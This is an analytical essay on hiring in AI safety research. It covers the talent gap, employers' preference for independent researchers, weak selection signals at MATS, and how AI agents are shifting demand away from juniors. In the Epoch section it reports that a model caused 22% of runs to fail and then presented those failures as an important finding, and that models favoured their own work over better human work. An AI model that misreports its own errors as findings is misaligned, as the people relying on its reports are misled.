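Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ all the capable people who wanted to join. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Many of them could have worked at companies like Google and Meta, or already did. He also knew of people who had been turned down by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind but whom, in his view, somebody should clearly have hired.

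Hobbhahn guessed that the field had twice as many capable people as places if "capable" meant able to contribute within a month of starting work, and 20 times as many if it meant able to contribute within half a year with decent mentorship. He based this only on his impressions of who was applying and who was turned down, and he acknowledged that founding an organisation had biased him.

MATS's figures for 2026 allow a rough comparison. It had 1.5 applicants per offer counting only the people on mentors' ranked lists, and 4.1 counting everyone who got a test or interview. Neither ratio measures ability directly, because mentors may rank only as many people as they have room for and may interview people who turn out to be unsuitable. Still, the ratios make a gap of two to four times plausible and give little support to a gap of 20 times.

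Independent research was a poor alternative. Hobbhahn thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and grants were hard to get. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people between $100,000 and $300,000 each for a year. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, he expected the loss to be small, because most of their staff would not otherwise have worked on safety.

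One objection is that new organisations would need supervisors and good research plans, which were already scarce. Hobbhahn replied that every senior researcher had once been junior, and that people who had managed teams elsewhere could start mentoring early. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, and develop its own plans later. This argument is reasonable for experiments with clear results, but less convincing for problems where even experienced researchers disagree about what counts as progress.

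Others told Hobbhahn that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and find jobs anyway, much as Todd had argued about science in 2015. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can reliably identify these people in advance. He also pointed out that the argument would justify stopping the field's growth at any size. If a few people do most of the work in a field of 500, the same will probably hold in a field of 10,000, and the larger field will have more of them.

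The number of places has grown since then. McAleese's count of technical staff more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. Several incubators, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures, now help people found safety organisations. Zurek guesses that founders start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of these achieve much. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025. MATS wants to double its staff by filling more than 40 full-time posts within a year, according to its *Recruiting Lead*.

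Some capable people still seem unable to find posts. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* followed more than 600 former fellows through LinkedIn and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Some probably wanted more training, but others may have failed to find a job. Some large organisations also told MATS Research that internal headcount limits had stopped them from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

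But a lack of posts cannot explain why existing posts stay empty. Zurek found that many fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for. These employers and programmes had money and space, so they must have wanted people unlike most of those who applied.

### Too few people who can work alone

In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people about what safety organisations needed, including senior researchers, leaders and funders. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* sorts researchers into three types:

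- **Connectors** develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Paul Christiano is one of the examples.
- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Different employers wanted different types:

| Employer or funder | First choice | Second choice |
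|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted Connectors, although many aspiring ones were applying to MATS and similar programmes. Most small organisations already had a founder whose ideas everyone else was there to test. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, said the ideas "would have to be really good". An employer could therefore receive a hundred applications from people who wanted to propose research directions and still have no one to run its experiments.

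Training could not fix this quickly. Iterators hired from other technical fields could need six months or more of further study. MATS gave its fellows only ten weeks for research, so it preferred applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" to fast learners who would have to start from scratch. Amplifiers were easier to find outside AI safety because management skills transfer well, but too few were arriving.

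The MATS staff began by testing a common claim that the field's main shortage was research leadership, and found that it applied mostly to medium-sized organisations. Even there, the ability to work with people often mattered more than original ideas.

Employers put more emphasis on independence in the 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS Research in late 2025. Senior staff had so little time for supervision that employers hired mainly people who needed almost none. Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew. References from professors were much less useful, because professors tended to describe all their students as brilliant.

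Some employers told Teichman that a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of about four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

Some jobs require experience that nobody can get outside the company. At the leading AI companies, one group of staff tests new safety ideas and another builds them into products. The second group has to, for example, make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill posts in the second group with engineers they already employ, who know the systems and have years of industry experience.

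BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar demand for people who can lead work from the start. The employers did not require years of experience in AI safety and would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. But most had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. Pay therefore explains part of the shortage of experienced people, because these employers can hire senior engineers with the right skills only if they are willing to take a pay cut.

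All this evidence is limited because MATS and BlueDot train people for the employers they interviewed, and they asked what those employers needed without counting vacancies. Nobody has published data on how long junior and senior posts stay open, which would test the explanation directly. Still, the interviews are consistent, and they explain how an employer can reject hundreds of people and hire nobody. They also suggest that the shortage sustains itself, since employers who hire only independent researchers give few beginners the chance to become independent.

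### Good applicants whom employers miss

The best evidence on selection comes from MATS (2026), which analysed applications to five of its programmes. For three of them, MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a standard coding test with the ratings that mentors later gave to those who got in:

| Programme | Chance that an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation between test score and mentor's rating |
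|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 78% | +0.02 |

If test scores were unrelated to admission, the middle column would show 50%. Applicants who did well on the test were clearly more likely to get in, but they did no better once admitted. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

This does not prove that coding is unimportant, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. Suppose a programme scores coding and research judgement out of ten and admits everyone with a total of 14. One fellow has 10 for coding and 4 for judgement, another has 7 for each, and a third has 4 and 10. If both skills matter equally, all three will do equally well, so the coding score will not predict their ratings. The coding score still helped separate them from applicants who were weak at both.

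Other parts of the application predicted little more. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores, education, experience and reviewers' judgements, which together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three programmes. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis had complete data on only 55 to 67 fellows per programme and used roughly nine pieces of information about each fellow in the later two. With 55 fellows, nine random numbers per fellow would explain about 17% of the variation on average.

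MATS concluded that reviewers could identify the weakest applicants, but that ranking those in the top fifth was "largely guesswork". A fellow's success also depends on the project and the mentor, which reviewers cannot assess from an application. Mentors' ratings are imperfect too, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

If so, many of the people MATS narrowly rejected were probably as good as some it accepted. But this does not explain unfilled posts, because an employer who cannot tell ten good candidates apart can hire any of them. Poor selection leaves a post unfilled only when good candidates are rare or the employer is very afraid of making a mistake.

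A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 500 people apply, each stage of the process passes 80% of suitable candidates and 10% of unsuitable ones, and errors at one stage are independent of errors at the others.

| Suitable people among 500 applicants | Suitable people left after three stages | Unsuitable people left after three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

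An unreliable hiring process does more harm when experienced people are scarce. Losing about half of the suitable applicants leaves plenty to choose from if there were 25, but if there were only two, the process loses both in about one search in four, and the employer has nobody to hire after reading 500 applications. Adding another stage would remove more unsuitable people but make this outcome more likely.

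Changing the selection process may help less than critics expect. The ratings MATS collected barely changed between its sixth and ninth programmes, although it had begun to centralise its reviews. MATS concluded that the quality of applicants limited its results more than the scoring did.

Programmes also make administrative errors, as when SPAR sent yeedrag a rejection by mistake. Zurek warns that such errors become more likely when staff have thousands of applications to read and little time for each. MATS used language models to grade applications in the first two stages for summer 2026, but Zurek found that staff at most programmes distrusted AI for this, except perhaps to remove the most obvious mismatches.

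### What experienced outsiders reported

Evidence from the applicants' side comes from 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with leaders and recruiters in the field. The sample is mostly non-technical, with professionals from areas such as policy, law, operations and communications as well as technology, so their experience is only indirect evidence about technical research. Most of these professionals had responded to an earlier article about problems with hiring, which probably attracted people who were already frustrated.

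One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who did not know what was in them. Seven of the professionals found employers cautious about hiring, and by some accounts employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong hire.

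Three organisations struggled to judge qualifications gained outside the field, and nine applicants did not know what evidence employers wanted. Some employers looked for attendance at the right events or familiarity with the community's vocabulary. A lawyer or product manager with 15 years of experience could easily lack these and still be capable of the work.

But the employers had reasons for caution. Some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less relevant background did very well. Recruiters also met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, which they had apparently used AI to tailor to the job. As AI makes good applications easier to write, employers are likely to rely even more on people they know, which will make it harder for outsiders to get hired.

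Together, these accounts are good evidence that employers are slow to fill non-technical posts and sometimes assess applicants on the wrong things. A technical applicant can at least show working code or a published experiment, which an employer can judge without knowing the applicant's former profession.

### How AI changes the demand for researchers

AI systems now write much of the code that junior researchers used to write. Teams at some leading companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than junior engineers, because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite.

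An example with invented numbers shows how this can reduce the demand for juniors. A research project needs 10 hours of senior time, to choose the question and judge the results, and 90 hours of coding and running experiments. A team has one senior researcher with 30 hours a week for projects and two juniors with 40 hours each. The juniors' 80 hours are enough for about 0.9 projects a week, which takes only nine hours of the senior researcher's time, so hiring another junior would increase output.

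Now suppose AI agents reduce the coding and experiments to 15 hours per project, but the senior researcher needs five more hours per project to check the results. The team can then complete two projects a week, more than twice as many as before, using all 30 hours of senior time but only 30 of the juniors' 80 hours. Another junior would add nothing unless they could also choose questions or check results.

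Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how far models can do this part of the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by what Epoch expects of its employees. The best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement.

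In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A beginner might make the same mistake, and an experienced researcher would have to catch it either way.

The models improved within a month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better human work, which makes them unreliable judges of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) likewise found early evidence that AI could not yet automate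 AI research.

These weaknesses are in the same skills that safety employers struggle to find. They may not last, given how quickly the best score rose. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Thirteen days at that rate would cost as much as a company researcher for a year, by Farquhar's 2017 estimate. A well-funded team can now buy a lot of coding at short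 notice, which was impossible in 2017, but it still needs somebody to decide how to use it.

Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Ryan Kidd likewise explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* why demand for Iterators, long the type employers wanted most, is starting to change.

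These forecasts are somewhat uncertain. MATS's interviewees disagreed in 2024 about future needs, and MATS Research has not formally checked how well that year's findings held up. Cheaper experiments could also make more projects worth doing, which would create work for more people.

No safety team appears to have published how many junior researchers it hires each year, so outsiders cannot tell whether junior hiring has begun to decline. The growth of fellowships at MATS and Anthropic shows that demand for beginners has not collapsed. But a fellowship commits an employer to only a few months, so fellowships could keep growing even as permanent junior posts became scarcer.
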